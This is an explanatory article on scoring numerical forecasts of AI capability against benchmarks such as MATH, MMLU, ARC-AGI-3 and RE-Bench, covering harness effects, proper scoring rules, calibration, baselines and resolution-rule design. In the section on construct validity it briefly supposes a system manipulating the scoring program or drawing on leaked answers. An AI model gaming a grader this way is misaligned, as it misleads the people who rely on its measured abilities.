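# Testing quantitative forecasts of AI capability against benchmarks

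## What it means to check a capability forecast against a benchmark

A quantitative forecast of AI capability is a numerical prediction of how well AI systems will do something by a certain date. Forecasters usually tie the number to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure that researchers use to compare AI systems. When the date comes, anyone can look up the score and see how far off the prediction was. People on forecasting platforms have done this since at least 2020, and the research organisation Epoch AI did the same for a survey of 2025 forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Working out what the comparison shows about the abilities of AI systems is harder than making it, and one well-known case illustrates most of the difficulty.

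In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Their central estimate for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual figure was 50.3%. Steinhardt wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (2022) that progress was "much faster than predicted".

The claim here concerned the state-of-the-art score, meaning the best accepted score by any system on a benchmark at a given date. "Accepted" needs a resolution rule, a rule fixed in advance that says which result settles the forecast. As Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, describes it, the figure that counted was the highest accuracy anyone had credibly claimed for a machine-learning system by the date, provided that nobody had trained the system on the test problems. And the forecasters gave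 more than a best guess. They gave a predictive distribution, a forecast that assigns a probability to every possible outcome, so that one can ask how unlikely they thought a score of 50.3% was as well as how far it lay from 12.7%. (Very unlikely: it fell in the far right tail.)

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. It gives the previous published best as 6.9%. If the Google researchers had released their result a day later, the same forecasters would have been judged slightly too optimistic.

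### What a benchmark score is

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. Each problem is an item, which means a single task or question in a benchmark. In one item, a boy has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the system has to work out how many different groups of two marbles he can choose. The system writes out an answer and marks the final result. A program then compares that result with the reference answer, which is 7 here, and treats equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The score is the percentage of items with a matching final answer, with no credit for the working.

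So a score is a count of successes on particular items under particular conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record on AI progress, writes this down as an equation. Without its subscripts it reads

$$Y = h(\theta;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

*Y* is the recorded score. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the capability of the model at that date, which nobody observes directly. The function *h* describes how a particular benchmark, in a particular version, turns capability into a score; a hard test and an easy test have different *h*, so the same model scores differently on them. The remaining letters are for the conditions:

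- *p*, the protocol, covers how the testers prompt the model and what they let it do. Much of this sits in the harness: the software, prompts, tools and memory management through which a model takes a benchmark.
- *r* is the budget of resources at the time of the test, such as the number of attempts or the amount of text the model may produce.
- *j* is the judge, whether a program, a person or another model, that decides which answers count as correct.

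Finally, ε (epsilon) is error, including luck. If the items are independent draws, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points on 5,000 items and about 11 points on 20 items. This matters when comparing models with humans on MATH, because the human scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper come from only 20 problems per person. Those scores range from 40% for a student who disliked mathematics to 90% for a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

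Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not estimate it. It shows what else could have changed when a score changes. On MATH, for example, Lewkowycz and colleagues reported two scores for their largest model, Minerva 540B. It scored 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem, and 50.3% when it produced 64 solutions per problem and the testers took the most common final answer. Voting helps because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so errors are spread among them and the correct answer is more likely to be the most common. The model was the same in both cases, so the 16.7-point difference came from changing *r* and adding the voting step in *p*. A forecaster who predicted the model perfectly but did not consider voting would still have missed by that much. The forecasters at 12.7% would have been far too low on either figure. The judge also differed a little from the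 original one. Lewkowycz and colleagues used algebra software that treats 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number, while Hendrycks and colleagues matched text after applying formatting rules.

θ looks like a single number in the equation, but Costa points out that it may have several dimensions. Even a school mathematics problem draws on more than one ability. The solver has to understand the wording, sometimes recall a fact about the world, and then carry out a calculation without slipping. A model that reads well and calculates badly can end up with the same *Y* as one with the opposite profile.

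### Three kinds of forecast

Forecasters in the MATH contest had to predict the score AI would reach by a given date. This is the easiest kind of forecast to check, since the outcome is a number on the same scale as the prediction.

Other forecasters start from a score and predict when some system will reach it. A common version fixes both the threshold and a deadline and asks for a probability. An example is Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, a question about a test of very hard mathematics on a public forecasting platform; the answer turned out to be no. The two forms are closely related. Write *S(t)* for the state-of-the-art score at date *t*, and *T*ₓ for the first date on which it reaches *x*. A record can only rise, unless someone withdraws a result or corrects the test, so the record stands at *x* or higher on date *t* exactly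 when *T*ₓ has already come:

$$\Pr(T_x \le t) = \Pr(S(t) \ge x)$$

A complete set of score forecasts also contains the date forecasts, but the same error can look small in one form and large in the other. Where the record climbs two points a year, a four-point error in the score is a two-year error in the date. Where the record leaps, as on MATH, a small error in the date can be a large error in the score. A forecast that the record would pass 40% on 1 July 2022 would have been almost exactly right, while a forecast of 50% for 29 June would have been off by more than 40 points.

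A forecast can also extrapolate a trend over model size instead of time. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in accuracy against model size and estimated that a score of 40% would require about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They called this impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Minerva passed 40% with 540 billion parameters, around 5 × 10¹¹. The calculation was explicitly conditional on the old trend, so it is unfair to call it a failed prediction of what would happen, but a reader who used it as a guide to timing would have been badly wrong.

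The remaining kind of forecast is a claim about capability in the world, for which a benchmark score is only evidence. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), the researchers Barnett and Besiroglu objected to a post that put more than 30% on the world already being in the last few years before extremely dangerous AI. They listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. Three were benchmark thresholds, including more than 90% on MATH without a calculator, and the others included a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher. Both researchers conceded the bet in 2023.

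The concession settled the bet but not the claim about danger. Readers pointed out at the time that someone could hold the original view and still decline the bet, since giving one claim a 30% probability does not commit anyone to even odds on a different claim. Barnett wrote in the discussion that he saw "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. A bettor can lose on every listed threshold and still believe, without contradiction, that this gap exists.

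Claims about the world are also harder to resolve than claims about benchmark results. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger revisited predictions made that January. One gave a number for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. By early March that number already looked too low. Another prediction was that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The blogger at first thought events had refuted it, but on a closer look found the matter ambiguous.

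Benchmarks such as ForecastBench, from *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), measure how well AI systems make predictions, which is different from testing forecasts of AI capability.

### From a correct score to a correct forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI systems will reach some level of mathematical or programming ability, names a score as the test, and the score comes out as predicted. It is tempting to conclude that the forecast about the ability was right. That conclusion needs five premises:

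1. The recorded score followed the resolution rule.
2. The forecast did better than an easy alternative, such as "no change".
3. The benchmark still separated stronger from weaker systems at that level.
4. The score tracks the capability that the forecaster named.
5. One number is enough to represent that capability.

Any of them can fail while the others hold.

A model's scores on the same benchmark can differ by more than any plausible forecasting error, depending on how it is tested. In September 2026 the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between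 requests and condenses long conversations. A forecast of 65% would have been off by about 2 points in the first harness and 35 in the second, and the forecaster may never have heard of the difference between them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of similar settings on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW had itself printed, used scores from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%.

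Smaller rulings about which results count can also change how accurate a forecast appears. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the crowd's distribution for June 2023 ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%, just below that range. Steinhardt notes that a further technique in the record-setting paper improved performance by about 10% but did not count because it used training data that the rule excluded. Had it counted, the result would have been at or above the crowd's median.

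An accurate forecast doesn't prove insight, because when scores on a test have stopped moving, anyone who predicts the current score will do about as well. In late 2020, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14* (2020) asked for the best score on a test of language understanding. The crowd said 90.5 and the result was 90.4, but Hendrycks and colleagues were by then describing SuperGLUE as a test that researchers solved simply by training enormous models. By contrast, the MATH forecast of 12.7% missed by 37.6 points, yet this notorious failure still beat a guess of no change from 6.9%, which would have missed by 43.4.

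A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates stronger from weaker systems. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. In the second harness, a forecast of 98% would have been close to all six scores, and so would have given very little information about any of them. Scores on MATH also approached the ceiling. For the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), the crowd forecast was 95%, and the result at the start of 2025 was 94.8%. Because the scale ends at 100%, even a forecaster who expected far stronger systems than the ones that existed could not have missed by more than 5.2 points.

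Another question is whether the score measures the named ability at all, which psychologists and test designers call construct validity. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability* (2026) argues that a high score supports a claim about a capability only if success still requires that capability. This condition fails if the answers have leaked or if the system can manipulate the scoring program. In the discussion under Steinhardt's post, one reader cited a score of 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could run programs. The reply was that a program can try a thousand candidates and keep the one that works, which tests the ability to write a short script. The organisers' rule barred calculators, so the 84.3% did not count. Under a laxer rule it would have counted, but it would still have been poor evidence about mathematical reasoning.

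The last premise fails when a model is better at one skill than another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *AI in math* compares the ECI with separate indices for software and mathematics, and finds that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software than their general ECI would suggest and worse on mathematics. A forecaster who predicted a typical Claude model's general ECI exactly, and read it as a measure of both skills, would have underestimated the model's software ability and overestimated its mathematics. The overestimate would be slight for recent models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose mathematics indices are within one point of their general ECI, but the software advantage has persisted.

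## How a numerical forecast is scored once the result is known

Suppose two forecasters both give 60% as their best guess for next year's record on a benchmark, and the record turns out to be 70%. The first had been 90% sure that the score would land between 58% and 62%, while the second had given a range of 40% to 80%. Both missed by ten points, but that figure doesn't show that the first forecaster was badly overconfident and the second was not. Steinhardt, in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), raised the same issue about MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. His forecasters' central estimate was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. This was a bad miss given the width of their distribution, because the result lay in the far tail, as it did on MATH.

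### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule grades a predictive distribution against the result. If the score is a penalty, lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse.

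Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a system will pass some threshold, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it falls to 0.30.

Squaring the distance fixes the problem. The Brier score for a stated probability *p* and an outcome *o* is

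$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2$$

If the forecaster's real belief is *q*, her expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so reporting her true belief is her only optimal strategy.

The logarithmic score works for yes/no questions and for full distributions. Write *f(y)* for the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result *y*. The penalty is

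$$\text{Log score} = -\ln f(y)$$

The logarithmic score is proper. If a forecaster believes in the density *g* but reports *f*, her expected penalty changes by ∫ *g* ln(*g*/*f*). The negative of this integral is ∫ *g* ln(*f*/*g*). Since ln *t* is never more than *t* − 1, that is at most ∫ (*f* − *g*), which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. The change in penalty is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if *f* and *g* agree.

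The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution *F(x)*, the probability that the result is *x* or lower:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The symbol **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 when *x* is at or above the result *y* and 0 otherwise. At each *x*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the record be at most *x*?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. The CRPS is also proper, because reporting one's true belief gives the best expected Brier score at each threshold and therefore the best expected total. Reporting *F* when one believes *G* raises the expected CRPS by ∫ (*F* − *G*)².

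Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS is in the same unit as the result, here percentage points, and that for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the result. The CRPS can therefore be used to compare single-number forecasts with full distributions on the same scale.

### One result, two rankings

Suppose two invented forecasts of a benchmark score are both normal distributions. The narrow one is centred at 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the wide one is centred at 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The wide one puts under 0.1% probability on scores below 0% or above 100%, which is small enough to ignore. The result is 80%.

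For a normal forecast both scores depend on *z*, the distance from the centre to the result in standard deviations:

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right] \qquad \text{Log score} = \ln\sigma + \tfrac12\ln 2\pi + \tfrac{z^2}{2}$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The narrow forecast has *z* = 4 and the wide one has *z* = 2.

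| | Narrow (60 ± 5) | Wide (50 ± 15) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 5 × (3.9997 + 0.0003 − 0.5642) = **17.2** | 15 × (1.9090 + 0.1080 − 0.5642) = **21.8** |
| Log score | 1.609 + 0.919 + 8 = **10.53** | 2.708 + 0.919 + 2 = **5.63** |

The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, but the wide one has a much better log score. The narrow forecast was closer to the result, since nearly all of its probability lay about 20 points away, while the wide forecast's lay about 30 points away on average. But the narrow forecast gave almost no probability to scores right around 80%. The wide forecast gave them more than 130 times as much, which is why its log score is better by 4.9.

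Of these two forecasts, the narrow one scores better under both rules for any result from 54% to 69%. From 70% upwards, the wide forecast scores better under the log score, but the narrow one still scores better under the CRPS. If both forecasts had been centred on 60%, the rules would hardly have disagreed. The wide forecast would have scored better under the CRPS once the result was more than 7.5 points from the centre, and under the log score once it was more than 7.9 points away.

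*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from epidemiology. The first forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and the actual count is 190. The first gets a slightly better log score because its tail is heavier. The second does better on a score closely related to the CRPS, with 87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better. Bracher and colleagues argue that if the count were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, because a planner preparing for its pessimistic scenario would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118.

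*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) takes the other side, objecting that the CRPS gives its best score when the result lands at the median of the forecast, however little probability the forecaster put there. Someone forecasting AI capability could easily expect a new training method either to work, giving a benchmark score of about 80%, or to fail, giving about 20%, with little chance of anything in between. A result of 50% would earn that forecaster a better CRPS than either of the results she expected. The log score avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability given to what happened.

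Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to the actual result gets an infinite penalty, which makes their average penalty infinite too. Bracher and colleagues report that the organisers of a US influenza forecasting contest capped the penalty at 10 for this reason, which made the rule improper. Benchmarks add another problem, because a test with 50 items has only 51 possible scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that when forecasters give smooth densities for a result that can take only certain values, they can improve their log score by putting tall, artificial spikes on those values. Organisers can avoid this by asking for a probability for each possible score, or by using the CRPS.

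Which scoring rule to use depends on what the forecast was for. If the aim is to decide between two views of AI progress, the log score is better, because the difference between two log scores measures how strongly the result favours one view over the other. If people used the forecast to prepare for something, a close forecast was useful even if it was overconfident, and the CRPS gives credit for closeness. Both scores are easy to report, and when they rank two forecasts differently, the result probably fell far into the tail of one of them.

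### Coverage and percentiles

A forecast can score badly because its central estimate was off or because it was too confident, and it takes several results to tell which. The simplest check is to compare coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasters' intervals, with the share they claimed. If someone gives 90% intervals on fifty questions, about forty-five results should fall inside.

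Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who answers "between 0% and 100%" nine times out of ten, and gives an extremely narrow interval the tenth time, gets 90% coverage without saying anything useful. Honest forecasts can also have similar coverage but differ greatly in quality. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution whose centre moved every time. One forecaster knew the current centre. Another knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and made the same forecast every time. Their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, but the second forecaster's intervals were about 40% wider and her average CRPS was worse, at 0.78 against 0.56. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should aim for the narrowest distributions that still have the right coverage.

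Bracher and colleagues recommend the interval score for forecasts given as ranges. The penalty is the width of the interval plus, if the result falls outside it, 2/α times the distance from the result to the nearest end, where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside. The Metaculus crowd's central 50% interval for MATH in June 2023 was 8.8 points wide and missed the result of 69.6% by 1.1 points. With α at 0.5, the penalty is 8.8 + 4 × 1.1 = 13.2. An interval from 65% to 80% would have contained the result but received a larger penalty of 15 because of its width.

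Coverage also can't show which way the forecasts were wrong. This requires the percentile at which each outcome fell. That percentile is *F(y)*, the probability the forecaster gave to results no higher than the actual one. In the worked example, 80% was at the 97.7th percentile of the wide forecast and above the 99.9th of the narrow one. If the forecasts are good, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions: a tenth fall below 10, a tenth between 10 and 20, and so on. Gneiting and colleagues explain how to interpret departures from this pattern. Percentiles bunched at both ends suggest that the distributions were too narrow, and percentiles bunched in the middle suggest that they were too wide. A steady increase in the number of percentiles towards one end means the forecasts were biased.

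Suppose the outcomes of ten benchmark questions fell at these percentiles:

58, 71, 77, 84, 88, 91, 93, 96, 97, 99

Seven of the ten results are inside the central 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That is a little low, but it could be bad luck. It is more telling that all ten are above the 50th percentile. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times (½ to the tenth power). The forecasters consistently predicted too little progress. If some of the three misses had been below the 5th percentile and the rest above the 95th, coverage would be the same, but the diagnosis would be overconfidence with no bias.

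Pooling questions can hide bias in the forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found evenly spread percentiles across all questions, but only because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other things, such as the number of new papers. He also had to reverse the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher number always meant faster progress.

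A forecaster's distribution can be too narrow because the platform limits its width. Hypermind, the platform that ran Steinhardt's contest, capped the spread that forecasters could enter on some questions. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought the cap might be why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. On MATH, he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap.

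### Percentage points or log-odds

A one-point gain removes a larger share of the remaining errors when the score is already high. Going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty of them, while going from 98% to 99% removes half. Log-odds are a common alternative to percentage points for measuring forecast error. They are calculated as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. The difference between the actual and forecast log-odds shows by what factor the actual odds of a correct answer differ from the forecast odds.

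| | Forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | Odds, result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 1.94 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% | 10.9 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Invented case | 88% | 98% | 10.0 | 1.90 | 6.7 |

The MATH forecast missed by more than the MMLU forecast on both scales, by about 3.4 times as much in points and about 4.1 times as much in log-odds. The miss in the invented case is slightly smaller than the MMLU miss in points but almost as large as the MATH miss in log-odds, so its rank depends on the scale.

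Whether to score a forecast in percentage points or log-odds depends on what the reader wants to know. Points show how far off the forecast was about the share of tasks a system gets right, while log-odds are more useful to a reader who thinks of progress as cutting the error rate. Log-odds also keep forecasts near the top of the scale from all looking good, but they exaggerate small chance differences there. On a 100-item test, going from 98% to 99% takes only one more correct answer, yet it is a change of 0.70 in log-odds, which is larger than the entire error of the MMLU forecast.

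The choice of scale doesn't affect percentiles or coverage, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the possible results. Du shows that it doesn't affect differences in log score either, since the stretching multiplies both forecasters' densities at the result by the same factor. It does affect the CRPS. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the CRPS remains proper if one transforms the forecasts and results first, but that the ranking of forecasters can change. So anyone who uses the CRPS should choose the scale before the results are in.

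Bosse and colleagues also note that even a perfect normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of about σ/√π. This is 8.5 points when σ is 15 points and 1.1 points when σ is 2. An average CRPS over many benchmarks therefore mostly reflects the least predictable ones.

### Baselines and skill

A CRPS of 8 may be excellent on a volatile benchmark and terrible on one that has stopped moving. To judge it, one compares it with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made without special insight. The usual measure is skill:

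$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's penalty}}{\text{baseline's penalty}}$$

This works for penalties such as the CRPS, where a perfect forecast scores zero. Skill is then 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

The simplest baseline assumes that next year's record will be the same as this year's. The MATH forecast narrowly beat this baseline, with a skill of 1 − 37.6/43.4 = 0.13 in absolute error, but the baseline is easy to beat on a benchmark where scores are climbing. A record almost never falls, unlike wind speed, for which Gneiting and colleagues call the equivalent forecast "surprisingly skilful".

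Extrapolating the trend is usually a harder baseline to beat than assuming no change. Suppose a record went from 40% to 50% last year, a forecaster predicts 58% for this year, and the result is 62%. She missed by 4 points. Assuming no change would have missed by 12, so her skill against that baseline is 0.67. Extrapolating a straight line through the last two records would have given 60% and missed by 2, so her skill against the trend is −1, which is negative because the trend was closer to the result than her forecast.

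A forecast's skill score also depends on the starting date used for the baseline. In Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The starting record was 55.0%, or 71.7% if one includes OpenAI's model o3. The forecast has a skill of 0.73 against a baseline of no change from 55.0%, but only 0.23 against no change from 71.7%. The fair baseline uses what each forecaster could have known when answering.

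A baseline without any spread gets an infinite log score if the record changes at all, so the log score needs a baseline with a distribution. Prieto used a uniform distribution over the allowed range, which is easy to beat. For wind, Gneiting and colleagues added each of the 19 most recent errors of the no-change forecast to the latest reading. One could build a baseline for a benchmark the same way, by adding yearly gains seen on other benchmarks to the current record. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested something like this and gave the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which performance rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. A baseline that included a few such jumps would have given a meaningful probability to a result like 50.3% on MATH.

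Skill scores describe performance well but are a poor basis for paying forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, because the forecaster's penalty is divided by the baseline's, which also depends on the result. When the result lands close to the baseline, the divisor is small and any error lowers the score more. A forecaster paid by skill on a single question therefore has an incentive to shade her answer towards the baseline. The incentive weakens as the number of independent questions grows.

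### Five questions can be little more than one

Epoch AI's survey covered five benchmarks, and on four of them the result was above the median forecast. Even if the questions were independent, at least four of the five results would be above the median 19% of the time by chance. Benchmark questions are rarely independent, because a new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same year, and a forecaster who didn't expect it will guess too low on all of them.

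Suppose the forecasting errors on *n* questions are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ. The average error is then as uncertain as the average of this many independent errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five questions with an assumed correlation of 0.8 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent questions. They give barely more evidence than one question would about whether forecasters are generally too cautious. Adding more benchmarks for the same year hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. With a correlation of 0.3, five questions would count as 2.3. Five results are too few to estimate the correlation well, so 0.8 is only an illustration, though the correlation is very likely positive.

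The same problem affects the ten percentiles above. If one surprise pushed all ten results up together, the chance of every percentile being above 50 is closer to one in two than to one in a thousand. Bracher and colleagues note that the standard test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension for this kind of dependence. Forecasts for successive years are also dependent. Steinhardt's 2021 contest covered four benchmarks in each of four years, giving sixteen results. But once MATH had jumped to 50.3% in 2022, any forecast for a later year that assumed slow progress was already likely to be too low.

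Correlated errors make comparisons between benchmarks more precise, because the shared part of the error cancels out. If forecasts are too high on software and too low on cybersecurity in the same year, a general surprise about AI progress can't explain the difference. More evidence about the general pace has to come from other years, preferably from forecasts made after the previous results were known.

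## Designing a benchmark and a resolution rule that can settle a forecast

Scoring rules need a known result to score a forecast against. To get one, someone has to choose a benchmark and write a resolution rule without knowing which systems will exist when the forecast falls due. If they choose badly, forecasters' scores may depend more on the wording of the question than on their beliefs about AI.

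### What the benchmark needs

A benchmark for forecasting should start with low scores, because a record that starts at 85% has little room to rise, which makes it hard to show that a forecast was wrong. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But scores that close to zero gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from, because they didn't show whether models were almost able to do the tasks or nowhere near. About six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

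The items should also range widely in difficulty. If AI systems improve steadily and manage a test's hardest item five years after its easiest, the record score climbs by about 20 points a year, and people who disagree about the pace of progress will soon see whose forecast is closer. If all the items are about equally hard, the record stays near zero and then shoots up within months, so the test can only check forecasts of when the jump will happen. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, has a good spread. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, their account of the survey they organised, that the fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the quickest task and about 25 hours for the slowest.

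Some items will have wrong reference answers or broken tests. If 6 items in 100 do, a perfect system scores about 94%, and a forecast of 97% can come true only if a system reproduces some of the mistakes. Designers therefore need to estimate and publish the error rate. For example, Epoch AI tried to explain why the best score on SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 near 81%. It doubted that faulty items were the reason, because analyses available at the time put them at 5 to 10% of the benchmark. But it couldn't tell whether the rest of the gap to 100% was a real weakness in the models or chance.

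Private items protect against memorisation. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of memorisation in Google's Gemini 3. ARC Prize's earlier tests represent coloured grids as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt had neither named the test nor explained the code. ARC Prize infers that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. Private items aren't enough if the public examples closely resemble them, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, keep the solutions that a program verifies, and train on those. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

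A human baseline lets readers compare a benchmark score with human performance, but "human level" can mean different things. On Cybench it is 100%, because at least one professional team solved each task. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, it is 72.4%, the average for computer-science students. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who predicts that AI will reach human level on ARC-AGI-3 could mean 48% or 100%, so the question writer has to specify which.

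The organisers also have to freeze the items and the scoring procedure. For Cybench, Binksmith and his co-organisers limited the question to the 40 tasks in the original release, so that it wouldn't change if the maintainers swapped in newer problems. They told forecasters that the starting record was 35%, but later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1.

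Finally, a named body should run the test, so that every important model is run under the same conditions and developers don't grade their own models. This is expensive. ARC Prize lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for each of its GPT-6 Astra runs.

### RE-Bench: one score from seven different tasks

RE-Bench, a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, shows how many decisions can go into a single number. It has seven open-ended research-engineering tasks, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Two tasks are scored on running time and three on loss (a measure of a model's prediction error), where lower is better, and two are scored on win rate, where higher is better.

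It makes no sense to average seconds with win rates, so METR converts every result to a common scale on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. In its simplest, linear form the conversion is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{start}}{\text{reference} - \text{start}}$$

Suppose the starting code takes 10 seconds, the reference solution takes 6, and an AI agent's solution takes 5. The agent scores (5 − 10)/(6 − 10) = 1.25. The benchmark score is the agent's average score on the seven tasks.

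Since a solution can beat the expert's, scores can exceed 1. Epoch AI gives maximums of 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.8 and 1.48 for the seven tasks, which average 1.82. Some forecasters in the survey predicted more than that, and after reading their explanations, Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the maximum at all. That may be a little harsh, since Binksmith and colleagues describe the maximums as estimates of what people could reach in a week, and put the maximum without a time limit at around 2.0. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore extremely ambitious but perhaps not impossible. It would help to print the maximum next to the answer box and state whether it is a mathematical limit or an estimate.

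The averaging also gives some tasks much more influence than others. A system that reached the maximum score on the two tasks with maximums above 2.5 and made no progress on the other five would score 5.04/7 = 0.72, which is higher than the median human expert's score of 0.66 after eight hours.

The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, achieved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made 128 attempts of 30 minutes at each task, and the scoring program picked the best. Binksmith and colleagues accepted this because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. The full rule appears in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction-market version of the question. An AI system may not use the internet if the humans couldn't, and its computing may not cost more than paying a person to get the same result. If there is evidence that a system trained on the tasks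 and gained substantially from it, the organisers adjust or disqualify its score.

On SWE-bench Verified, the same organisers accepted only one attempt per problem, because a software engineer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests. They therefore excluded OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, which they describe as the best of five attempts. They followed the sensible principle that AI systems should get the same advantages as people doing the same work, and no others.

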